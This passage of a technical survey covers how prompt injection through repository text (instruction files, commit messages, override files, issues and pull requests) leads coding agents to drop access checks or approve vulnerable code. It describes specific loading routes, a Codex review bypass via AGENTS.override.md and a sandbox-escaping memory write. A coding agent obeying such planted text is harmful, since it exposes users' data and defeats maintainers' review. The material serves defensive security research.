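# Prompt injection through repository files, commit history and diffs that leads coding agents to weaken authentication or authorisation

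## Coding agents, repositories and access checks

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a project's code and runs commands through tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. To do a task, the agent reads much of the project's text, including source files, documentation, the record of past changes, bug reports and changes that outsiders propose. Many people write that text, and one of them may be an attacker. While the agent is doing an ordinary task for an honest developer, the attacker's text may lead it to weaken the code that decides who can log in to the finished product and what each user may do there.

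### From request to merged change

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of how they changed. Git, the program that most projects use for this, stores the history as a series of commits. A commit is one saved set of changes, with an author, a date and a message in which the author explains the change. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes, and it is what a reviewer normally looks at. Sites such as GitHub add places for discussion, including issues and pull requests. An issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature, usually with comments under it. A pull request is a proposal to take some commits into the project. It includes a title, a description, the commit messages and the diff, and it stays open until someone with permission merges it into the main code. Strangers can also propose changes this way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute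 to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes how open-source contributors work on their own copy of a project, called a fork, and send pull requests from it.

Suppose a small company has a web application that shows customers their invoices. Old invoices fail to open, a customer files an issue, and a developer tells a coding agent to fix it. The developer's request is only part of what the model receives. The software around the model, called the harness, gathers the input, runs the tools and enforces permissions. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first input as the vendor's standing instructions, followed by any rules or skills the user has set up, and then the request itself. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step, whatever the source.

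After that the agent works in a loop, which Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write in two lines:

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T}), \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; \mathcal{E})$$

In round $i$, the model $M$ reads the context $C_i$ and chooses tool calls $T_i$ from the set of tools $\mathcal{T}$. The harness executes them in the environment $\mathcal{E}$, here the developer's machine, and adds the output to the context for the next round. When the agent opens the file that handles invoices, the file's text enters the context, and when it looks up who last changed that file and why, the old commit messages do too. The agent edits, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Some harnesses also load certain files and recent commit messages before the model makes any tool calls. After a dozen rounds, the context may consist largely of text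 that the developer did not write and has not read. The harness labels each piece of text with a message role (system, user, tool and so on), which indicates to the model how much authority the piece has.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request for review. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* tells developers to check the work thoroughly before they merge it. It adds that the person who gave Copilot the task cannot approve the result, but this rule applies only in projects that require approvals. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no record of human review, though a developer may have read the diff without leaving a comment. Of 9,428 closed agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected from 489 popular Python projects up to November 2025, maintainers merged 7,293, or 77%.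 GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* describes a typical approval in which the tests pass, the code looks clean, and the reviewer merges it without noticing that an agent wrote it.

The reviewer may also be an agent. Many projects run automated jobs on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration (CI), and a coding agent can be one of those jobs. For *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 job definitions that refer to Anthropic's ready-made version, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. Some of these may not be reviewers that start without a person's consent, the setup they tested. An agent that does start this way typically holds a credential that can write to the repository, and it can run shell commands.

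### Authentication and authorisation in one request

Suppose Maria, a customer of the invoicing company, has logged in and clicks on an invoice. Her browser sends the server a request for `/api/invoices/1042`. The server has to establish who sent the request, which is called authentication, and does so by looking up the session cookie that came with it. It also has to decide whether Maria may see invoice 1042, based on whose invoice it is. This decision is called authorisation, and code that does either job is an access check.

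A program can authenticate users properly but fail to check what each user is authorised to see. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ABSENTIA*. Their server rejects anyone who isn't logged in, but then fetches an invoice using only the number in the web address. Any customer with a login can therefore read everybody's invoices by changing the number. The fix is to add a condition to the database query requiring the invoice to belong to the logged-in user's account. An attacker can restore the flaw by getting an agent to remove that condition, and the login page will still work as before.

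Duarte and colleagues write authorisation as a relation, $permitted(u, r)$, which holds when user $u$ may act on resource $r$. Each application defines that relation for itself. The faulty invoice code would be correct in a product where invoices are shared documents, so nobody can write a general rule that recognises the mistake. They collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects and ran CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used programs that search source code for known patterns of error, but neither found any of the flaws. A language-model agent without a set procedure found 3. Their system, which takes the same model through the application one address at a time, found 19, and a second model confirmed about half of everything the system reported.

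Those were ordinary flaws in finished code, and the search covered whole applications, with a median of 220 addresses each. A deleted condition is easier to spot in a diff, where it appears as a deleted line, but the reviewer still has to know that the line mattered. Duarte and colleagues describe the harm caused by a broken access check at OpenReview, a site that runs peer review for machine-learning conferences. In November 2025 the flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, and people who had the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

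### Instructions and data in one stream

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a model will read, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Before then, prompt injection had meant a user typing hostile text into a chatbot. They observed that once a model fetches web pages, emails or code for a user, a third party can send it text without access to the user's machine. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program.

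Most of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and mock applications built on GPT-4, with aims such as getting a user to reveal their real name. In the one demonstration that involved code, they put instructions in a comment inside a software package and opened the package in an editor with GitHub Copilot, which at that time only suggested the next lines. The instructions changed Copilot's suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding text and weakened considerably inside larger applications. They also suggested, but did not test, that subtle changes to a package's documentation could bias Copilot towards insecure code, which is closer to weakening access checks than anything they demonstrated.

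Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, or small pieces of text. Databases avoid the same problem by letting a programmer pass a user's text in a separate slot, where it cannot become part of the command, but a language model has no such slot. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the root of the problem as the lack of any structural boundary between what the developer wants and what a file contains. Vendors train their models to give more weight to the higher message roles, and Isbarov and colleagues report that the strongest models increasingly resist instructions in the body of a pull request. However, that resistance is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until some version gets through.

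Prompt injection can make a chatbot produce bad text, which the user can ignore, but it can make a coding agent take harmful actions. Liu and colleagues loaded poisoned rule files, which hold standing advice for an agent on how to write code, into the editors Cursor and Copilot. They then gave the agents normal coding tasks and recorded which commands they ran. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. Some changed authentication settings, but those settings governed logins to the developer's own computer. The study tested whether attacks could make 2025 versions of both products run commands, and it did not measure how readily an agent would remove an ownership check from a product's code. It does establish that a file in the project can be enough to redirect an agent during a legitimate task.

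### The attacker's position

How much an attacker can do depends on which text they can write and whose agent will read it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a survey that found live attempts on GitHub, contrasts READMEs with issues. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page, and visitors' agents read it, whereas anyone can write an issue, which the maintainers' own agents read. The table extends this contrast to the other routes of attack. The instruction files in its third column are those, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as guidance for the agent.

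| Attacker | Access to the project | What the attacker can write | Whose agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | None beyond the public pages | Issues and comments; the title, description, commit messages and files of a pull request, including instruction files | The maintainers' agents that sort issues, review pull requests, run in CI or write code |
| A contributor with a merged commit | Past changes now in the main code | Code comments, documentation, tests, and commit messages in the permanent history | The maintainers' agents on later tasks, and those of anyone who copies the project |
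| The author of a dependency or template | None; the project imports the author's files | Source code, documentation, rule files and skills | The agents of every developer who imports them |
| Someone with a maintainer's account | Full | Any file, issue or label, and approvals and merges | The agents of the other maintainers and of visitors |

Isbarov and colleagues assume the attacker in the top row, an outsider who can use the public forms but cannot change the main code or access secrets. GitHub has recently given maintainers ways to restrict those forms. *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that a project can let only people with write access open pull requests, and *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) announced the same limit for issues. Everyone can still comment under the pull request setting. An open-source project that depends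 on outside contributions loses a lot by adopting either restriction.

Injected text in a merged commit can affect a coding agent months later. A reviewer might skim a long code comment and see nothing wrong with it, and an agent working on the login page might later read that comment as part of the project.

Dependencies, the outside packages that a project builds on, give an attacker wider reach because many projects can use the same package. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Git submodule, a second repository nested inside the first. Whoever controls the submodule controls some of the files in an otherwise legitimate project. Skills, short files of advice that developers download for their agents, are even easier to distribute. Liu and colleagues note that publishing one requires only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. They cite a scan by the security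 company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 public skills.

An attacker may also control a maintainer's account, either by stealing it or by being a hostile owner. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an owner can change code, create and tag issues, and review and merge pull requests. Injection helps this attacker least, because they could delete the ownership condition by hand. It might still hide their role, since the commit would come from a colleague's session and carry the colleague's name. Injection helps the outsider most, because it could change code that they have no right to touch.

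### What the attacker gains from a weakened check

In most experiments on coding agents, the attacker tries to steal a secret or run a command. *Beyond the Payload* counted an attack as successful only when a planted secret reached the attacker's server. One advantage of weakening a check instead is that the change lasts. Li and colleagues point out that hostile text returned by a tool stays in the context only until the session ends. A merged change stays in the code and goes out with the next release. The attacker needs no further contact with the agent and can log in months later as an ordinary customer, using his own password, and request invoice 1042.

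There may be no visible sign of a problem in the meantime. The harness may ask the developer before it runs a dangerous command, a safeguard that Lee and colleagues describe, but the developer asked for an edit to the invoice code, so that edit may not stand out. The tests are unlikely to help either. A functional test of the invoice page logs in as Maria, requests her invoice and checks that the page returns it. This test passes whether or not the ownership condition is present. Only a test that logs in as another user and checks that the request is refused would fail without the condition, and many projects don't have such a test for every page.

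In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents produce vulnerable code that passes functional tests when no attacker is present. They confirmed 170 such cases in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security tasks, or about one in six. In nearly half of these cases, the agent had left out a protection that the task required. Some frameworks included a reviewing agent that did not stop these cases, but the count covers only flaws that got through, so it does not show how many the reviewers caught. All runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents, but functional tests can miss these flaws whichever model writes the code.

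*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) studies an attacker who rewrites the issue that a repair agent works from. Its strictest measure counts only patches that fix the reported bug, pass every test and contain a vulnerability. The attacker mainly tries to plant command injection, where a user's input ends up in a system command. A pattern-matching scanner can often trace that kind of error from input to command, but a missing ownership check leaves no such path to trace.

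## How repository text reaches the model and what authority it gets

A harness adds repository text to the context at three points: when the developer starts the agent, when the agent first touches a folder, and when a tool returns its output. The text's message role usually depends on the point at which it was added, and who wrote it makes no difference.

### What loads at launch

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a typical Claude Code session in which a developer asks Claude to fix a login bug. The request takes up 45 tokens, and by then the harness has already loaded about 7,900. More than half of those are Anthropic's own instructions, and the project's CLAUDE.md accounts for another 1,800. The rest includes notes from earlier sessions, short descriptions of the available skills, and facts about the environment. A separate block holds the Git branch, the list of changed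 files and the recent commits. The token counts are illustrative. In a real session, too, the developer would not see any of this loaded text in the terminal.

The invoicing company's CLAUDE.md might explain how to run the tests and require every query for customer data to filter by account. Claude Code collects instruction files from the starting folder and every folder above it, and combines them rather than replacing one with another. Anthropic warns that if two of them conflict, the model may follow either one. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files by path, up to four levels deep, so one added line can turn an ordinary document into instructions. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project imports something from outside the working folder, but an attacker who can add files to the project doesn't need an outside import.

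Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md file before loading it. Such comments could otherwise carry instructions that a human reviewer would miss when viewing the file rendered as a web page. The comments still reach the model if the agent opens the file with its ordinary reading tool.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), lists the parts of Codex's first prompt, which have a fixed order. The tool definitions and OpenAI's instructions come first, followed by a message with the developer role, which ranks between system and user, describing what the agent may do on the machine. The project's instructions, a description of the environment and the request that the developer typed follow in that order, all with the user role. Claude Code similarly receives the text of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's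 *How Claude remembers your project*. In both products, then, a line that an attacker has added to an instruction file ranks as high as the developer's own request.

Li and colleagues found that Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenClaw and Qwen Code gave project instruction files the system role, the highest-ranking role, and that Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline added a listing of the project's files to the context with the user role. Anyone who names a file or folder in the project can therefore put a few words into the model's context, even if the agent never opens the file.

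Most harnesses use HTML-like tags to mark where each source, such as a skill description, begins and ends. These tags are ordinary text, and Li and colleagues warn that planted text can imitate them to blur the boundary between sources.

### What loads when the agent touches a folder

Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md file when the agent reads, writes or edits another file in that subfolder, rather than at launch. Viewing a file with a shell command such as `cat` also triggers this. An agent that fixes the invoice page will therefore load any CLAUDE.md in the invoices folder, even if it would not have chosen to open it. Projects can also have rules that load only for files in certain places. In Anthropic's example session, a rule for the API folder loads when the agent opens the login code. The developer sees a one-line notice with the rule's name but not its text.

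Automatic loading raises the text's authority. If the agent opened the nested CLAUDE.md itself, the text would come back as tool output, which has the lowest role. When the harness loads the file, the text enters with the user role. Li and colleagues point out that this also happens with material the agent has only downloaded to look at. In one of their demonstrations, Claude Code unpacked a website template into a temporary folder and opened its main page. The harness then loaded the skills stored alongside it, the agent chose to use one, and a command written by the attacker ran on the developer's machine. That attack aimed to run commands, but a skill with bad advice about access checks would load the same way.

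Text loaded in this way does not last as long as the main instruction file. When a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. It then rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, but Anthropic says nested files are summarised with the rest of the conversation. Claude Code reloads a nested file in full when it next accesses a file in the same directory.

### What arrives through a tool call

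The agent has to request the rest of the repository. In Anthropic's example, it reads four source and test files totalling about 6,900 tokens, and then a search and a test run add another 1,800. Code comments arrive with the files the agent reads, and older commit messages arrive when it looks up a file's history. The agent normally has to request issues, pull request descriptions and diffs too. The harness returns all of this with the tool role.

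Some setups give repository text the authority of the user's instructions. Aider, an open-source coding agent, has a mode in which it watches the project's files and treats specially marked comments as instructions from the user. A CI job can have a similar effect if its prompt includes the text of an issue, because the harness then sends that text with the user role even if a stranger wrote it.

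The table shows how the route and the role differed between three of the harnesses that Li and colleagues tested.

| Repository text | Claude Code 2.1.88 | Codex 0.120.0 | Gemini CLI 0.39.0 (nightly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in the starting folder | User role, at launch | User role, at launch | System role, at launch |
| Instruction file in a subfolder | User role, when the agent touches the subfolder | Tool role, if the agent opens it | System role, at launch |
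| Latest commit messages | System role, at launch | Tool role, if the agent looks them up | Tool role, if the agent looks them up |
| File names | System role, at launch, for new or changed files | Tool role, if the agent lists them | User role, at launch |
| Code comments, issues and diffs | Tool role | Tool role | Tool role |

Gemini CLI also has a mode that loads project instruction files on demand, and there they get the user role.

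An instruction file added in a pull request can reach the reviewing agent by two routes. The agent sees the file's lines in the diff, as tool output to examine. If the pull request's files are also on disk, the harness may load the new file as instructions for the review.

### Content, role and scope

Li and colleagues describe each source of context with three properties:

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

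Here $s_k$ is the content, $\rho_k$ is the role with which it enters the context, and $\sigma_k$ is its scope, the range of sessions in which the harness loads it. Session scope covers only the current run, project scope covers every run in that project, and user scope covers every project the developer works on. OpenAI ranks its roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google have four levels, but neither defines its ranking as explicitly as OpenAI does, so Li and colleagues worked out the order partly from the companies' documentation.

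Privilege escalation happens when attacker-controlled content from a source $S_j$ ends up in another source $S_k$, so that $s_j \simeq s_k$, and the second source has a higher role or a wider scope:

$$\rho_j < \rho_k \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_j < \sigma_k$$

Suppose the agent reads an issue on the invoicing project. The issue's text has the tool role and session scope, so it disappears when the developer closes the agent. If the text leads the agent to copy a sentence into the project's CLAUDE.md, that sentence has the user role and project scope from then on. A colleague who pulls the change and opens the project will load the sentence without having seen the issue.

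### Testing twelve harnesses

Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA to find out what harnesses load, and ran it on 12 of them, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A language-model agent first read each harness's source code and listed the sources the harness seemed to load text from. Because a model can invent sources, CORA then tested each one by putting a random string in it, starting the harness and intercepting the request to the model. The string's position in the request showed its role. CORA determined the source's scope by launching the harness twice in the project and once in a different folder. A source had user scope if the string appeared all three times, and project scope if it appeared only in the two project launches.

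The code reading produced 463 sources. CORA set aside 161 of these, mostly because nobody could put free text in them, and confirmed 282 of the remaining 302. It failed to set up the conditions to test the other 20, which may also be real. The researchers also spent 40 hours listing the sources in Codex and Gemini CLI by hand, and CORA found 66 of the 72 they listed.

Of the 282 confirmed sources, 183 entered the context with the system role and only 30 with the tool role. Harnesses therefore give their highest role to text from many places, few of which developers are likely to know about. The count includes configuration settings and files in the developer's home folder, which an outsider on GitHub cannot edit directly, so it doesn't mean that outsiders can write to most of the system prompt.

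The researchers derived 16 attack vectors from this analysis. Seven concern where the harness looks for text, two the tags around it, and seven the rules for choosing, replacing and reloading sources.

CORA also tested whether an agent would copy text from one source into another with a higher role or wider scope, and act on it after a restart. It tested all 1,761 such pairs. In the first run, the lower source contained an instruction to copy some text into the higher one. CORA then deleted the original instruction and restarted the agent with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the copied text loaded in 1,315 pairs and the agent acted on it in 1,034, or nearly 59% of all pairs. Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 acted on it in 31 of 51 pairs.

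The copied text contained harmless instructions, such as to add a tag to the reply, and a model might well refuse to delete an ownership check. Anthropic has also released newer models since. On the other hand, CORA's instructions all followed one simple template, and an attacker would word theirs more carefully. The results show that these routes work, but they are a poor guide to how often an attack on access checks would succeed.

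All of those tests depended on the model copying the text. Li and colleagues also found cases in which the harness itself gives an outsider's text a high-authority role before the model has made any decision.

### Commit messages in the system prompt

When Claude Code 2.1.88 started in a Git repository, it automatically ran several Git commands. One listed the first lines of the five most recent commit messages, and another listed new and changed files. The harness put the output in the system prompt, alongside Anthropic's instructions, where it stayed until the developer closed the agent.

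Whoever makes a commit chooses its message. Suppose a stranger sends the invoicing company a pull request that corrects some spelling, and a maintainer checks out the branch, which means copying its files and history into their working folder. If the maintainer starts Claude Code there and asks for a review, the five latest commits may all be the stranger's. The hostile text is in the commit message, so every line of code in the diff can be harmless. If the agent had looked up the same message with `git log`, the text would have had the tool role.

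The launch snapshot does not always include the attacker's commit. If a maintainer starts the agent on the main branch and only then fetches the pull request, the snapshot will contain the main branch's commits. A merged commit also drops out of the snapshot once five newer ones follow it. Li and colleagues' full demonstration used a commit that the maintainer had already merged, and its message led to changed agent permissions. They say the same design also exposes a reviewer of an open pull request to the attack, but they report no result for that case.

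Similarly, when Kimi CLI starts a helper agent to explore a project, it gives the helper the recent commits in a message with the user role.

### Instruction files deep in a pull request

Claude Code and Codex search for instruction files from the starting folder upwards. Gemini CLI also searched downwards at launch, through up to 200 folders, and loaded every GEMINI.md it found. A pull request can add such a file many levels down, in a folder that looks like build output. When a maintainer checks out the branch and starts Gemini CLI to review it, the file becomes part of the instructions for the review. The file could influence the verdict or lead the agent to add vulnerable code while fixing the pull request.

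Li and colleagues' end-to-end test used a whole repository instead of a pull request. In their scenario, a security expert wants to understand an unfamiliar project. He reads the GEMINI.md files in the main folder and a few obvious subfolders, finds nothing wrong, and runs Gemini CLI in a sandbox, which is supposed to stop it from changing anything outside the project. The harness loads a hidden GEMINI.md that he missed. The agent follows that file's instructions and uses a built-in tool to save a note to the user's global memory file. The sandbox doesn't stop this because the tool is allowed to write there.

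The planted text has moved from project scope to user scope. Deleting the suspicious repository won't remove it, and Gemini CLI will load it in every other project on the machine. A developer who examines a stranger's code could later have an attacker's rule about permission checks in the agent's context while working on an invoicing application. The test covered only planting persistent text, so it did not measure whether the agent would act on such a rule.

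### An override file that replaced the review rules

Codex normally reads AGENTS.md, but version 0.120.0 also recognised AGENTS.override.md. If both files were in the same folder, it loaded the override and ignored AGENTS.md. This let a developer set aside the shared rules temporarily, but it also meant that a pull request could switch off the project's rules without changing AGENTS.md.

Li and colleagues tested this on a small web server written in C, where Codex reviewed every pull request automatically and a later step merged whatever it judged correct. The project's AGENTS.md instructed the agent to run the full tests, treat data from web requests as untrusted and never pass it to a system command. The attacker's pull request added a diagnostics page that passed request data to a system command, so anyone who could reach the page could run commands on the server. It also added an override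 file that narrowed the review to exclude the new code. Codex reported no vulnerability and approved the change. When the researchers submitted the same code without the override, Codex identified the flaw and asked for changes.

The comparison is useful because the code and the review prompt were identical in both cases. But the override both removed the project's security rules and told the reviewer where not to look, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Li and colleagues present it as a demonstration and report no success rate over repeated runs.

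The flaw was also easy to recognise, since passing web data to a system command is dangerous in almost any program. An ownership check, by contrast, depends on the application's own rules, and AGENTS.md may be the only place where the invoicing company has written down that customers must not see each other's invoices. If so, an override could do harm just by taking that file's place, even without an instruction about where to look. This is a plausible extension of the result, but the experiment did not test it.

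### Why an unmerged pull request can already act

A pull request can supply instructions to a coding agent before it is merged. Maintainers tend to think of a stranger's code as entering the project only at the merge, and reading an unmerged pull request is mostly safe for a human. But a coding agent often checks out the pull request to review it, which puts the stranger's files on disk in the places where the harness looks for instructions. The harness finds these files by name and location, and does not check whether anyone has approved them unless its developers or the project have configured it to load rules only from the trusted branch.

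Rejecting the pull request therefore doesn't keep its text out of the context, because by then the model has already read the text and may have acted on it. In the Codex example, the approval was supposed to keep the text out, but the text helped to produce that approval.

Trust prompts offer limited help. Several harnesses ask developers whether they trust a folder before loading its settings, but maintainers will usually have trusted their own project long ago, and checking out a pull request changes the contents of that already trusted folder. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports tests in which a trusted repository's settings could make Codex or Claude Code run an attacker's program before the developer had typed anything. In Claude Code, the program ran in place of Git when the harness made its automatic Git calls at startup.

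### What vendors have changed

Li and colleagues reported their findings to all 12 projects. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions meant to reduce the risk. The researchers don't specify which of the 16 vectors those releases address, so the override and the downward search may still be present.

Codex has become stricter about commands that a repository can start. According to Datadog Security Labs, version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, from projects that the developer hasn't trusted. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has also fingerprinted each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the developer reviews it. Codex should therefore ask the developer about any hook that a pull request adds or alters, even in a trusted folder. These protections apply only to hooks, and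 an instruction file can influence a review without one.

According to Claude Code's documentation from November 2026, files in subfolders still load when the agent touches them. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code has also been able to read AGENTS.md, but only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above it. Anthropic states that Claude Code does not read AGENTS.override.md, but by default a newly added CLAUDE.md would replace AGENTS.md in a project that relies on it.

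Anthropic has narrowed the automatic loading of skills. According to its release notes for 6 November 2026, when the sandbox for shell commands is on, a subfolder's skills load only if the developer starts the agent in that subfolder or moves there. Three days later, Claude Code on Windows stopped following relative paths, the kind Datadog used in its test, when it searches for programs such as Git.

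The position of the commit messages is less certain. In May 2026 Anthropic's walkthrough still placed recent commits at the end of the system prompt, so this was documented behaviour and not a quirk of the version that Li and colleagues tested. The release notes from 30 October to 10 November list no change to it. It is safer for a maintainer to assume that the first lines of the latest commits still reach the model with the highest role, and to read those lines before starting the agent on a stranger's branch.

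## How repository text changes what the agent is trying to do

When the invoicing company's developer asks an agent to make old invoices open again, the request doesn't say how the page should behave, which rules the code must follow or what a good fix looks like. The agent has to work these out from the repository, so an attacker who can write to the repository can influence all three.

Suppose the attacker wants the agent to drop the ownership condition, the part of the database query that restricts Maria to her own account's invoices. The attacker can try this in four ways. They can order the agent to remove the condition (a direct command), or falsely claim that another part of the system now does the check (a misleading statement). They can add a rule to an instruction file saying that queries should not filter by account (a convention), or contribute code that lacks such a condition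 and wait for the agent to copy it. The final edit may be identical in all four cases, but to avoid making it, the agent would have to notice something different in each.

### Direct commands

A direct command is an instruction in a comment or rule file to do something the developer did not request. The agent treats it as part of the job and carries it out alongside the real fix. To resist, the agent has to recognise that whoever wrote the command had no right to give it.

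In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding agents ran malicious commands placed in rule files. They wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and tried them on five open-source projects. The agent's task was to reorganise each project's code without changing what it does. Success rates ranged from 41.1% for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor in its automatic mode. An attack counted as successful even if the agent ran only part of the command, but in a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes had run in full.

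The attacker's wording mattered much more than the developer's. In a subset of 20 attacks, 15 to 19 still succeeded when the researchers reworded the developer's request or changed the task. Removing the text that presented the command as a required part of the work cut successes from 15 to one or none. So even these mid-2025 models did not follow every command they found in a rule file.

Most of these attacks were meant to run commands in a terminal, but in one variant the planted text told the agent to write the harmful command into the project's main program. The agent did so in 277 of 314 runs (88%). Planted instructions can therefore change a product's source code as well as the developer's machine. However, a strange system command is easier to spot in a diff than a missing condition.

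Two of the attacks targeted the login settings of the developer's own computer. They succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts across five combinations of editor and model. In one run, Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the commands even though it described the change as sensitive, and it asked the developer to review them.

### Training a model to rank instructions

The main way to make a model resist direct commands is to train it to rank instructions by message role and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed this method at OpenAI and described it in *The Instruction Hierarchy*.

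The model shouldn't ignore every instruction from a low-ranking role, so Wallace and colleagues distinguish aligned instructions from misaligned ones. An aligned instruction serves the same goal as the higher-ranking messages. For example, a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks it to. A misaligned instruction, such as an order to become a gardening assistant, opposes the higher-ranking messages or has nothing to do with them.

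To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the researchers took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts and put the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as though the instruction were absent. If $h$ is the higher-ranking text, $d$ is the legitimate lower-ranking material and $m$ is a misaligned instruction inside that material, the aim is roughly

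$$\pi_\theta(y \mid h, d, m) \approx \pi_0(y \mid h, d)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the source of the original answers, and $y$ is the answer. For web browsing, the researchers treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned. They trained a second model to write injections that worked on the first model, and used those injections as training examples.

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The trained model was also more likely to refuse harmless requests in two tests. They expected that powerful attacks would still work.

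*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking of instructions into five levels and gives more serious violations more weight in training. It claims that no earlier published method went beyond three or four levels. But adding levels helps only when the problem is a conflict between instructions.

The training is limited because it depends on separating $m$ from $d$. An order in a code comment to delete a check is a plausible $m$, but a false claim that another server does the check looks like part of $d$, the information the agent needs for its work. An agent that ignored every statement in the project's comments and documentation would be a poor programmer. Code that the agent imitates also belongs to $d$ and may contain no sentences, while a convention in an instruction file arrives as part of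 $h$. Ranking therefore defends against direct commands but much less against the other three routes. This is an inference from how the training works, since Wallace and colleagues did not test coding agents.

### Suggestions in the issue being fixed

Even a direct request can get past the ranking if it appears in the task description. When a developer tells an agent to fix an issue, the agent has to take some direction from the issue's text, which a stranger may have written. A suggestion there about how to write the fix can look like an aligned instruction.

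Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, tested this on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from GitHub projects. The attacker wanted a patch that fixed the bug and passed all the tests but contained a chosen vulnerability. The researchers added a few suggestions to each issue in the style of a helpful developer, with a plausible reason such as easier debugging. They tested three agents, each with four models. The attacker had one attempt and no access to the model's internals.

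According to the project page for *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, between 4.3% and 6.0% of the correct patches from the simplest agent had a security weakness even without an attack, depending on the model. The attack worked best when it asked for extra logging that exposed sensitive information. This version succeeded 40.7% of the time against the OpenHands agent with GPT-5 mini. With Kimi-K2, it raised the rate of this vulnerability from 0.8% to 54.2%.

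The other three vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another user's browser), SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query) and code that executes arbitrary input. These were generally much harder to induce, and no model's average success rate was above 14.0%. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents often add logging anyway, whereas training has taught them to avoid functions that execute arbitrary input. They also found higher average success rates for the more capable models and attribute this to better instruction-following.

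A general reminder in the system prompt to write secure code reduced the logging attack's success rate against Kimi-K2 from 54.2% to 43.3%. In another test, the researchers forced the agent's intermediate steps to match a recording of a run without the attack, but the final patch still contained the vulnerability 47.5% of the time. They attribute this to contamination of the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. A simpler explanation is that the suggestion was still in the context when the model wrote the patch. Either way, a developer who watched only which files the agent opened and which commands it ran would have missed the attack.

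In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) got a higher peak rate by generating misleading issues for repair agents. Across three agents and five models, up to 91% of the functionally correct patches contained the vulnerability, compared with less than 20% for earlier attacks. The attacker mainly wanted command injection.

None of these vulnerabilities is a missing access check. Getting a model to drop an ownership condition might be as easy as getting it to add logging, because dropping the condition doesn't require any function known to be unsafe. But the model may have learned to associate such conditions with security and keep them. The results on issues don't show which is more likely.

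### Misleading statements

Many web applications sit behind a gateway, a server that receives each request first and passes it on. Suppose the agent is speeding up the invoice page and reads in a comment that the gateway now checks who owns each invoice. The comment contains no instruction, but if it were true, the query's ownership condition would be redundant and removing it would be a sensible simplification. The agent is still trying to write correct code for the developer, but it now has a false belief about what correct code requires. To find the error, it would have to inspect the gateway, whose configuration may be in another repository.

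Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this case in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that puts the project's AGENTS.md file in the system prompt. In each run the agent worked through 12 coding tasks in random order, with ten runs for each model and condition. The researchers measured goal drift, meaning how often the agent stopped following a rule in AGENTS.md.

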